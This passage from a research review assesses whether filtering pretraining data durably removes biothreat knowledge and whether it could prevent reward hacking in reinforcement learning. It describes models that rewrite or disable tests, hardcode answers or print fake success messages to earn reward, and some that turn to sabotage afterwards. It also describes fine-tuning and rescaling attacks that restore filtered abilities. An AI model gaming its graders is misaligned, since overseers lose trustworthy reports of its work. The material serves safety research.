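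The researchers also had the model rank variants of viral proteins by properties that laboratories had measured. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on viral data, the correlation between its ranking and the measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of another model trained on data that included such viruses. They also got useful predictions without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity. The model had apparently learned features from the permitted sequences that also apply to the excluded ones. But the researchers fitted the formula using 5,600 labelled viral examples, so the model hadn't rebuilt the ability from permitted data alone.

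Wei and colleagues had no copy of Evo 2 trained without the filter. Matching the perplexity of harmless data is a sensible target, but an unfiltered Evo 2 might have done better or worse.

### Protein models and the cost of recovery

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained the missing comparison models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They took an existing design for models that learn from protein sequences and pretrained it at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in EleutherAI's study.

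As with Rathi and Radford's language models, filtering did more damage to larger models. On a ranking task like the one Wei and colleagues used, going from the smallest model to the largest improved performance on viral proteins only 36% as much with filtering as without it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally. When the researchers filtered out only some families of viruses, performance on the other families mostly stayed the same. So the models learned about each family largely from data on that family, and reconstructing knowledge of a filtered family from its distant relatives looks difficult.

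Fine-tuning on the removed data nevertheless restored the lost performance. The researchers estimate that the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 in GPU time. The cost rose with model size, and larger models needed more tokens because they had more performance to recover. Maiwald and colleagues note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford's finding on how the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery changes with model size. Each model in the protein study comes from a single training run, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

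For the question of reconstruction, the most relevant result comes from fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. These are data that the filter would have allowed. The researchers also tried a mixture that included viral proteins, and measured on two benchmarks how much of the original gap on viral proteins each kind of training closed:

| Benchmark | Non-viral data only | Mixture including viral data |
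|---|---|---|
| ProteinGym | 63% | 82% |
| EVEREST | 33% | 51% |

The 51% came from training that included viral proteins, so it does not show recovery from permitted data. The comparable figure for permitted data is 33%, measured on the stricter benchmark, whose proteins were absent from ProteinGym and not closely related to anything in the fine-tuning data.

Even these percentages overstate the recovery, because they compare a filtered model that has had extra training with an unfiltered model that hasn't. When the researchers gave the unfiltered model the same non-viral training, it improved too. On ProteinGym, the published figures imply a gap in correlation of about 0.116 before fine-tuning. After both models had trained on the same data, the gap was 0.091, so the non-viral training closed only about a fifth of it. Much of the filtered model's improvement seems to have come from learning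 the ranking task, which any model can learn from non-viral examples, and less from learning what it had missed about viruses.

### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. This challenges the natural explanation for the tamper resistance of EleutherAI's models, which is that an attacker has to teach them the missing information from the beginning.

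They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another. If D is the removed text and Θ is the trained model's parameters, a perfect filter gives

I(D; Θ) = 0

because D had no influence on training. A developer might hope to conclude from this that an attacker will need at least some large number of steps. Rosati and colleagues show that no such rule can hold for every model, using a tiny example.

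Let the input X be either 1 or −1, and let the correct answer be X itself. The model answers aX, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It therefore always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its error is

½(a − 1)²

and the slope of this error at a = 0 is −1. Fine-tuning moves a against the slope, so a single step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, and every answer is now right. The model contained no information about the answers, but its design made them very easy to learn. The same could be true of a filtered language model, since the permitted text may have taught it almost everything it needs to pick up the rest quickly.

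They also argue that two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. A transformer repeatedly multiplies one set of numbers, called queries, by another, called keys. If someone multiplies all the queries by 8 and divides all the keys by 8, the products stay the same, so the model gives the same answers. But fine-tuning adjusts the queries and keys separately, so the rescaling can change how fast the model learns.

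A simplified case with one query a and one key b shows the effect. Let g be the slope of the error with respect to the product ab. A small training step of size η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, so the product changes by about

−ηg(a² + b²)

When a and b are both 1, the bracket equals 2. When a is 8 and b is 1/8, their product is still 1 but the bracket is about 64, so the same training step moves the model about 32 times as far.

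Rosati and colleagues tried this on EleutherAI's unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned each for 293 steps on questions from the biology test itself and kept back 100 questions to measure what the models had learned. They repeated each run three times with the questions in a different order, and got these averages:

| Model | Queries multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
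|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions about as well as the ordinary unfiltered one. It could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the ordinary filtered one. The paper's introduction concludes that EleutherAI's tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", which is the particular way the same model is written down.

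The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers sped up the filtered model but never ran the unfiltered model with the same speed-up. By their own theory, a safeguard should be judged by the fastest form of the model an attacker can easily reach, so a fair comparison would speed up both models. On the held-back questions, the sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the ordinary unfiltered one. The attack was also much shorter than EleutherAI's, and it trained the models on multiple-choice questions, including those that a model can answer by tricks, instead of on scientific papers.

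In its discussion, the paper makes a more cautious claim, that the result is "a limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or ...". That claim is well supported. The rescaling takes a single pass through part of the model and no extra data, so a developer who claims tamper resistance should test against it.

In a small experiment from the same study, the researchers scrubbed a small language model's ability to classify certain news topics, and the model took 252 steps on average to relearn them. A copy that had never had the special training on those topics learned them in 75 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the two copies also differed in how well they classified other topics, but it suggests that a model that hasn't been taught something can learn it faster than one whose developers tried to make it forget.

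### What does "held up" mean here?

"Held up" has to be relative to a test, and the tests differ most in what the model received after the filter had done its work:

| What the model received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | EleutherAI's models scored near chance on cloze and above it on multiple choice |
| Training on unrelated text | EleutherAI's filtered models did not regain the knowledge |
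| Training on permitted data for a similar task | The protein model regained part of the ability |
| Training on close relatives of the removed data | The genome model quickly learned to predict a missing species |
| Training on the removed data | EleutherAI's models resisted for 10,000 steps, while the protein models recovered |
| The answer in the prompt | EleutherAI's filtered models used it |

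The claim for EleutherAI's models, then, is that they lacked certain precise facts and learned them from scientific papers more slowly than models protected by circuit breaking did. EleutherAI concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50.

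They treat 10,000 steps of training as roughly what it takes to undo the filter. EleutherAI says its models withstood those 10,000 steps, so full recovery may take more. A better attack might also need fewer. Tests like these can only show that the attacks someone tried were not enough.

EleutherAI expects attackers to have more trouble collecting good training material than getting enough computing time. For real weapons knowledge, collecting it would take expertise and might be much harder than assembling the harmless stand-in. The protein researchers left this work out of their estimate because most of the sequences they needed are public. A filter for facts therefore lasts longest when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere and nothing similar can replace it.

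## Does the biothreat result carry over to reward hacking?

EleutherAI's researchers doubted that their result applied to every kind of harmful behaviour. Other teams had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, and some of the resulting models had become easier to attack. To reconcile these findings with the biology results, EleutherAI hypothesised that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge that a model learns from a small subset of documents, such as how a particular virus mutates, but not a propensity that needs no precise knowledge, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests.

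The idea is plausible because a model usually can't guess a fact it has never read, but it can be rude using words it learned from polite text. However, the researchers offer this idea only as speculation, and reward hacking doesn't fit neatly with either factual knowledge or behaviors like rudeness.

### What happened when researchers filtered toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages nearly free of toxic text. For some models they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, until these made up 5%, 10% or as much as 25% of the data. Every model got the same amount of clean text, and they trained each version twice.

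Up to a share of 20%, more 4chan text made a model's own writing more toxic, as anyone who filters would expect. But some 4chan text also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. These are toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from a benchmark called ToxiGen:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
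| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity, while it writes, away from a direction associated with toxicity. Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan text worked better than strong steering of the clean model, and it did less harm to general text prediction. Strong steering of the model trained with 4chan text scored 2.6 but did the most harm to general text prediction.

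To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues suggest that a model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its internal activity. A rare concept then shares its direction with others. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where the maximum is over all other concepts j. Steering subtracts some amount s of vᵢ from the activity, which changes the model's reading for concept j by −s(vᵢ · vⱼ). Eᵢ is therefore the largest side effect per unit of steering. In a tiny model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added data about it. If reward hacking works the same way, a developer who filters it out may find it harder to detect or suppress inside the model later.

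Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar problem with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained one model on all of it and another only on text that scored 0. Both models then learned to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless training like this can wear away a model's refusals. They measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded:

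| Pretraining text | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| All of the text | 38.8% |
| Only the text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The rephrased versions explained harmful material in context, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child about lynching. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but a filter that keeps only the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary history and news. The researchers warn that this risks a significant loss of factual coverage, so part of the five-point rise may come from training on text that covers fewer facts.

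EleutherAI then attacked a filtered and an unfiltered model from this study. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers worked nearly as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Prompts with examples of compliance worked substantially better on the filtered model. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly under fine-tuning in the biology experiments, was effective here.

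The hypothesis fits these results, but it rests on comparing studies that differ in much more than what they filtered out. The toxicity models were smaller, and the attacks and tests were different. Neither toxicity study also filtered out a body of facts, and EleutherAI didn't pretrain a model without toxic text. A fairer test would filter toxic text and a body of facts separately from the same corpus, then attack the resulting models in the same way.

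### Familiar words in an unfamiliar use

Rathi and Radford offer a more specific reason why toxicity differs from medicine. Their model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model, while refusing ordinary requests about as often. They think this was easy to learn because the model only had to distinguish material it had trained on from material it hadn't. Toxic text doesn't stand out in this way because a filtered model has still read nearly all of its words, just not in a toxic context.

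They checked this by testing whether the filtered models could tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease, both of which the filter had targeted. The models struggled, although they could tell medicine from other subjects about as well as the unfiltered model. Token filtering also mattered for the refusals, because removing whole medical documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

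Reward hacking looks more like toxicity in this respect. A submission that replaces its own test is made of words like "def", "test", "return" and "True", which appear in any corpus used to teach programming. The code would be familiar to a model, so a developer couldn't count on unfamiliarity to help the model learn to avoid it.

### Where reward hacking falls

The three things a developer might want to remove are in different positions. This table compares them with biothreat facts and toxicity. Its entries are rough judgements, because nobody has counted the documents for reward hacking:

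| Target | Source documents | Precision needed | Ease of restating | What later training supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat facts | Few, mostly specialist | High | Low, because technical terms are hard to avoid | Little, unless someone collects the papers |
| A particular hack | Few on the hack, many on the tool it exploits | High | Moderate, because code can take many forms | Chances to find it by trial and error |
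| Knowledge of its own training | A moderate number, mostly about AI | Low, since one sentence may be enough | Moderate | The fact that it is an AI, and experience of being graded |
| The general idea | Very many, in many genres | Low | High | Rewarded examples, if the model finds any |
| Toxicity | Very many | Low | High | Training against it, which further training can weaken |

Specific hacks are the part of reward hacking that most resembles biothreat facts. Suppose a testing tool reads a settings file from the folder that contains the submission, and a certain line in that file makes the tool skip every test. Using this trick requires knowing the file's name and the right line, and few documents describe it as a way to cheat.

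But many documents describe the file for legitimate purposes, so its name would fall far below EleutherAI's 40% threshold for blocklist terms. The developer would have to delete the tool's documentation or leave most of the information about the trick in the corpus.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to a related limit. They judge that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a more niche scientific topic. This makes sense if the text around the gap teaches most of what is missing, as it seemed to for the genome model that quickly learned to predict an excluded species. A single hack is a niche topic within software testing, a field that the developer wants to keep. Casper and colleagues also list as an open question whether filtering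 can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. (Casper and O'Brien also led the EleutherAI study, so their agreement with its hypothesis isn't independent support.)

The general idea of gaming a measure is at the other end. It is not strictly a propensity, but it shares the features that, according to the hypothesis, make filtering fail. The model needs no exact details and can learn the idea from many kinds of documents.

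A model's knowledge of its own training is an intermediate case. The relevant documents are easier to find, but a few missed sentences might be enough to teach it. This knowledge is also hard to separate from propensity, since the models that Tice and colleagues trained without text about AI made fewer misaligned choices. That result complicates EleutherAI's hypothesis, which lists following a particular set of principles among the propensities that filtering can't durably control. The two are still compatible if removing text can shift a propensity without making the shift hard to reverse. Tice and colleagues prefer adding text about well-behaved AI, which they think may not require filtering the rest of the corpus.

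### Was the idea ever absent?

EleutherAI's filtered models started near chance on the cloze test, so it made sense to measure how much further text would restore the missing facts. For reward hacking, a developer would first have to show that the model lacked the idea. If the model learned it from articles about sales targets and exam cheating, there is nothing to restore, and a test of tamper resistance would measure something else, such as how quickly the model learns a coding habit.

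An attacker also has to obtain suitable papers and train the model on them to undo a biothreat filter, whereas the developer's own RL may restore reward hacking by accident. We therefore can't convert the number of tokens of scientific text that a filtered model withstands into a number of RL steps.

Partial success means different things too. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs many pieces of knowledge at once, while a model that wants a higher score needs only one hack that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon takes ten difficult steps and a filtered model knows each with a probability of 10%. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that it knows all ten is

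0.1¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Now suppose that a flawed grader accepts any of ten hacks, and the model knows each of those with a probability of 10%. The chance that it knows at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰

or about 65%. The same filter would almost eliminate one danger and leave much of the other. Real knowledge comes in clusters, which makes the contrast less extreme, but a filter for hacks would still need to be far more complete.

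### What could still transfer

The biothreat result is still relevant, because a model may understand that graders can be fooled without knowing how to fool a particular one. Similarly, EleutherAI's filtered models could reason about biology when given an abstract but lacked the details themselves. If a grader has only obscure flaws, a model without detailed know-how may finish its RL training without finding one.

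*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some direct support, though from fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data. Its models worked on arithmetic puzzles in which they had to combine some numbers to reach a target. One file held the puzzle and another the test, and the model could rewrite both. A model could therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it could reach or making the test always return "True".

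Two of eight models learned to hack when trained with RL alone. The researchers then took models that hadn't hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks that had passed the test. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

The examples seem to have taught the model a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by disabling the test, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to hack through RL alone always changed the puzzle's target. The models differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain why their hacks differed. Still, removing the examples might have prevented some models from learning a particular hack, even if it couldn't rule out other hacks.

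These demonstrations showed hacking on the same task that the models later practised in RL. Pretraining text that describes a hack in passing would presumably have a weaker effect, so removing it should help less.

Better classifiers could also narrow the gap between biology and reward hacking. EleutherAI regards the accuracy of its filters as an engineering problem that developers can solve. Rathi and Radford made some progress with a classifier built from two small language models, one reading text forwards and the other backwards. The classifier can therefore use the words on both sides of a token, for example to tell a computer virus from a biological one. With 122 million parameters, it had an F1 score of 0.88 on medical tokens in web pages. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind EleutherAI's filter, scored 0.81 on the same task with more than three times as many parameters. A classifier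 that uses context well might recognise more of the reworded accounts that a blocklist misses, if someone can supply good examples of them.

Even the toxicity studies offer some support for filtering. Before any later treatment, Li and colleagues' model trained without 4chan text was less toxic than the others, so filtering did lower the initial propensity. The case for filtering reward hacking depends on a similar reduction in the starting rate, although Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate alone doesn't determine when hacking rises sharply in RL.

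A developer who also wants to train the model against hacking may do better to add text about hacking than to remove it. While developing *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's researchers noticed a tendency to reward hack in early experiments, so they turned the cases into training examples and included them in midtraining. They report that this improved the model's alignment. Xiaomi also cleaned up its RL environments and audited them throughout training, so it is hard to tell how much the examples contributed to the finished model's behaviour. If the examples did help, a strict filter on the topic would have removed useful training data.

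### Do larger models need cleaner data?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering must become more extensive as models get larger or learn more from each example. The answer depends partly on whether a model learns an idea once it has read a certain number of documents about it, or only if those documents make up a certain share of its training data.

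Suppose a corpus contains T target documents and a filter has recall r. The filter then misses (1 − r)T of them. If a model learns the idea from k documents, the developer needs

r > 1 − k/T

With invented values of 10,000 for k and 500,000 for T, recall has to exceed 98%. If the corpus were ten times as large and had ten times as many target documents, recall would have to exceed 99.8%. A model that learned twice as efficiently would halve k, so the filter could miss only half as many documents. If only the missed documents' share of the corpus matters, however, the required recall stays the same as the corpus grows, because the number of missed documents grows in proportion to the corpus.

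The evidence on this is mixed. Khalifa and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of poisoned samples (training examples planted to corrupt a model) was enough regardless of dataset size, but they argue that their own results suggest otherwise. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and models with more hacks in their data generally started hacking sooner in RL. They attribute the difference to the share of hacks. But because every set had 2,000 solutions, the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so this experiment can't separate the two.

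Comparing their experiments is more informative. Llama 3.2 3B hacked in less than 20% of cases after fine-tuning on the large set, which contained nearly 200 hacks, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on the small set, which contained 100. Fewer examples had a larger effect when they made up a larger share of the set, which favours the researchers' interpretation. However, the sets also differed in how much honest training they provided, and the model was small.

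Rathi and Radford's results with a medical filter are moderately reassuring about whether filtering works on larger models. Their larger models trained on more text, so a filter with the same error rate would have missed more medical tokens in total, yet filtering affected the larger models more strongly. But it only slowed their learning. Slower learning is an obstacle in medicine, where there is always more to learn, but it offers less protection against a simple idea that a model needs to learn only once. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their pretraining, to recover their medical ability.

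Developers may also have reasons to filter less. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, point out that filtering removes data when developers want ever more of it, and they mention anecdotal evidence that larger computing budgets favour looser filters. Their paper is about filtering for quality, not safety, but the same conflict would affect a safety filter, because a developer running out of good text will be reluctant to lose harmless documents in exchange for higher recall.

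The right level will also be hard to find by experiment. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch. With reward hacking the delay could be longer, because the failure might not show until after RL.

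## Would reinforcement learning teach reward hacking anyway?

Even if a filter removed everything about reward hacking from the training data, the model could still learn to hack during RL. It would only have to make an attempt that scores well for the wrong reason, which RL would then reinforce. The model doesn't have to intend the attempt as a hack or know what a hack is.

For example, a badly designed grader might run each submitted program and search its output for the words "All tests passed". Programming tutorials often end with a message like that, so a model trained on them will occasionally write a program that prints those words whatever happens. The grader passes the program even though it doesn't solve the problem, so RL makes the model more likely to include the message again. After enough training, the model might include it in every program, which is reward hacking even though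 the model has only picked up a habit.

A filter aimed at reward hacking would leave the tutorials in the corpus. The filter's benefit therefore depends on how RL makes rare attempts at reward hacking common, and on how often the first attempt comes from already having the idea of reward hacking.

### How one attempt becomes a habit

Many of the experiments on hacking in code use an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

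a = (q − μ)/σ

Here q is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes an attempt more likely if a is positive and less likely if a is negative.

If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a share m of the group passes, then for each passing attempt

a = √((1 − m)/m)

If a hack is the only one of a group's 16 attempts that passes, m is 1/16 and a is about 3.9. If eight honest solutions also pass, m is 9/16 and a falls to about 0.9. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can't solve honestly.

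Rewarding a hack on one problem can also make hacks on other problems more likely. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to estimate the size of this effect. In one of their two set-ups, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program can earn full reward by passing only those. Most programs that did this were simply wrong solutions, and few had the expected answers written into them. But writing in the answers eventually became the dominant behavior, and according to the simulator, problems with this kind of shortcut were the most likely to start the spread of hacking.

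### How rare would the first hack have to be?

The numbers in this example are invented. An RL run makes 1,000 attempts per training step for 1,000 steps, or a million attempts in all. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being a hack that the grader accepts, the chance of at least one hack in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance that an attempt is a hack | Hacks expected per step | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
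|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1 | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.001 | 63% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

A filter that lowered the chance of a hack per attempt from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would only delay the first hack from about the first step to about the tenth. Lowering it to one in a billion would prevent hacking in almost every run of this length. But in a run with a thousand times as many attempts, the chance of at least one hack would rise to 63%.

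How much a filter lowers p depends on why the model hacks. If the model hacks because it has read about other models doing so, removing those accounts could greatly lower p. If the hack comes from a habit like printing a cheerful message, p stays the same.

The example also simplifies what happens before and after the first hack. One rewarded hack might raise the chance of a hack from one in a million to only ten in a million. The next hack would then take another 100 steps on average, and other updates could undo the gain in the meantime. The chance can also rise before any hack appears. If RL makes the model write more of its own tests, the model may also become more likely to write a test that checks nothing.

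### Rare hacks in real runs

In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The prompt named the function that would test the answer, and the flaw let the model replace that function with its own version. Before RL, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts, which is about once every four steps at 256 attempts per step. The model learned to hack in every run the researchers observed, after roughly 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems, while models trained without the flaw stayed at about 0%.

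These runs lasted 200 steps, or about 51,000 attempts. If a filter had cut the starting chance of a hack to one in a million per attempt, a run of this size would have had about a 5% chance of containing any hacks. A filter that strong could protect a short experiment, but developers of commercial models can make far more attempts.

The same researchers also tried removing hacks from RL itself, by correctly labelling every successful hack and leaving it out of the updates. The hacking rate still gradually rose to 0.9%. The model had kept writing its own test functions alongside correct answers, and because those attempts weren't successful hacks, they stayed in the updates. Penalising the hacks instead kept the rate at about zero. Removing a behavior from the training signal may not be enough if a closely related behavior remains in it.

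In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking tended to come earlier with more attempts per problem, as the example suggests. It also tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because this grouped the hard ones at the end, and hard problems have few honest solutions to compete with a hack. The researchers used their simulator to choose four other orderings of the problems. With these, training took nearly twice as long on average as with four ordinary orderings before half of all attempts were hacks. A developer could get this delay without changing the pretraining data.

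Other researchers have struggled to get models to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* ran RL on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The problem descriptions contained hints, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. One possible reason is that each exploit worked on only some of the problems. In *Steering RL Training*, one exploit worked on every problem, so a success on one problem could help with all the others.

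EleutherAI suspects instead that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. In a separate experiment, its researchers fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (a smaller open model from OpenAI) each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models seemed about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to do it, so a filter that removed only knowledge of exploits might miss much of the difference between them.

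### Models that nobody had taught to hack

No model pretrained without the idea of reward hacking is available, so the closest substitutes are models whose developers hadn't already trained them with this kind of RL, and models that received no extra documents or hints about hacks.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, chose Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B because both were released in late 2024, just before RL with automatic graders became routine. Any hacking would then come from the new training rather than from earlier RL. The researchers let the models rewrite the function that tested their programs but never prompted them to do so.

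For about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the test function, but their versions contained real checks, which their programs failed. For about the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing. After 200 steps, Phi hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but a model that writes real checks and then fails them might just be writing tests, as programmers do. In that case, the hack developed from ordinary behavior, and RL selected the versions that happened to check nothing. The three phases are consistent with either explanation.

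Solving problems honestly also affected whether the models hacked. On easier problems, Phi kept finding honest solutions and never went back to hacking, though Llama did. The lower the researchers set a limit on how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the sooner hacking took over. This fits the GRPO formula, which reinforces a hack more strongly when fewer other attempts pass.

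Both models had the general idea of gaming a measure. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations. In one pair, one sentence was about closing support tickets without fixing anything and the other was about fixing the underlying problem. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two sentences of each pair to get a direction associated with taking shortcuts. This direction hardly changed during RL. Activity along it separated hacks from other attempts with a score of 97, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Comparison directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57.

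So when these models hacked, something like the idea in Kerr's article on pay was active inside them. That doesn't prove the idea caused the hacks, because it might only have become active as the model produced text that resembled a shortcut. Still, the researchers cut Phi's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% by reducing the reward for attempts that scored high on the idea. A developer whose filter had removed the idea might lose this way of detecting hacks.

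In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained much larger models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without giving them any documents about the hacks. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, helped by a task order that encouraged exploration. The researchers thought they had ruled out any hack that would work on every task in one set, but both models found one.

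GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before a hack, so it clearly had the concept. Kimi also hacked, but the researchers never saw it write explicitly that it was going to cheat. It may have hacked by habit, or it may have had the idea of cheating without writing it down.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the same pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with RL. On the same tasks, V3 reward hacked in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their shared pretraining text can't explain the difference. RL is the obvious explanation, although the rest of their post-training differed too. The comparison doesn't show whether R1-Zero would have hacked as much if the pretraining text had contained nothing about gaming a measure.

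### What text adds before RL

Some researchers add text about hacks before RL because they want the model to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* to study what else changes in a model once it learns to hack. In one version of the experiment, they described the hacks in the prompt. In another, they trained the model on synthetic documents about the hacks before running RL on Anthropic's own coding tasks.

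According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find hacks without such documents or prompts. If so, this is one of the better signs that filtering could work, because it suggests that even a capable model can go through a lot of RL without finding hacks that nobody has described to it. But the report is second-hand, and Claude's other training may have made it less inclined to look for hacks.

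At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models. They generated about 70,000 documents describing three hacks and trained each model on them twice, for a total of about 150 million tokens. After a short stage of training on instructions, they ran RL on exploitable programming problems. They also tried putting descriptions of the hacks in the prompt, along with a request not to use them, and once combined the two methods by accident:

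| What described the hacks | Olmo models | GPT-OSS models |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Learned to hack in most settings | Learned to hack in most settings |
| Documents before RL | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The models learned from the documents what the hacks were, but before RL they mostly didn't hack more unless the prompt slightly encouraged it. Models that had only the documents learned to hack during RL only after the researchers adjusted it to encourage more varied attempts. Evidently, a model can know about a hack without trying it. The researchers' comparison runs had the hacks disabled, so the results can't show whether the Olmo models would have found the hacks without the documents.

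Both studies used GPT-OSS 120b. Golechha and colleagues trained it on descriptions of the hacks, but it didn't learn to use them. Yudelson and Ivanov's copy hacked readily without that training. For this model, the choice and order of tasks seem to have mattered more than the descriptions.

Khalifa and colleagues came closest to testing filtering. In their experiments with arithmetic puzzles, a few hacks among the example solutions had led Qwen2.5-7B to hack in RL. When they removed those hacks, fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions and ran the same RL again, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

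This shows that removing a few examples can prevent hacking even when the exploit is easy to see. But the researchers had a perfect filter, because a program could check whether each example really solved its puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B hadn't learned to hack under RL alone, so the filter only had to keep the examples from teaching it to. Two other models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack without any examples, so this filter would have had nothing to remove.

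Text might affect what a model learns from hacking more than whether it hacks. After learning to hack, Anthropic's model also behaved badly in other ways, including sabotage. Golechha and colleagues found that hacking led to other bad behavior inconsistently, and Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no such behavior. One explanation Yudelson and Ivanov consider is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Without the documents, RL may teach only a collection of tricks. Their models often tried the first exploit they found in a new environment and then stopped, which fits this explanation.

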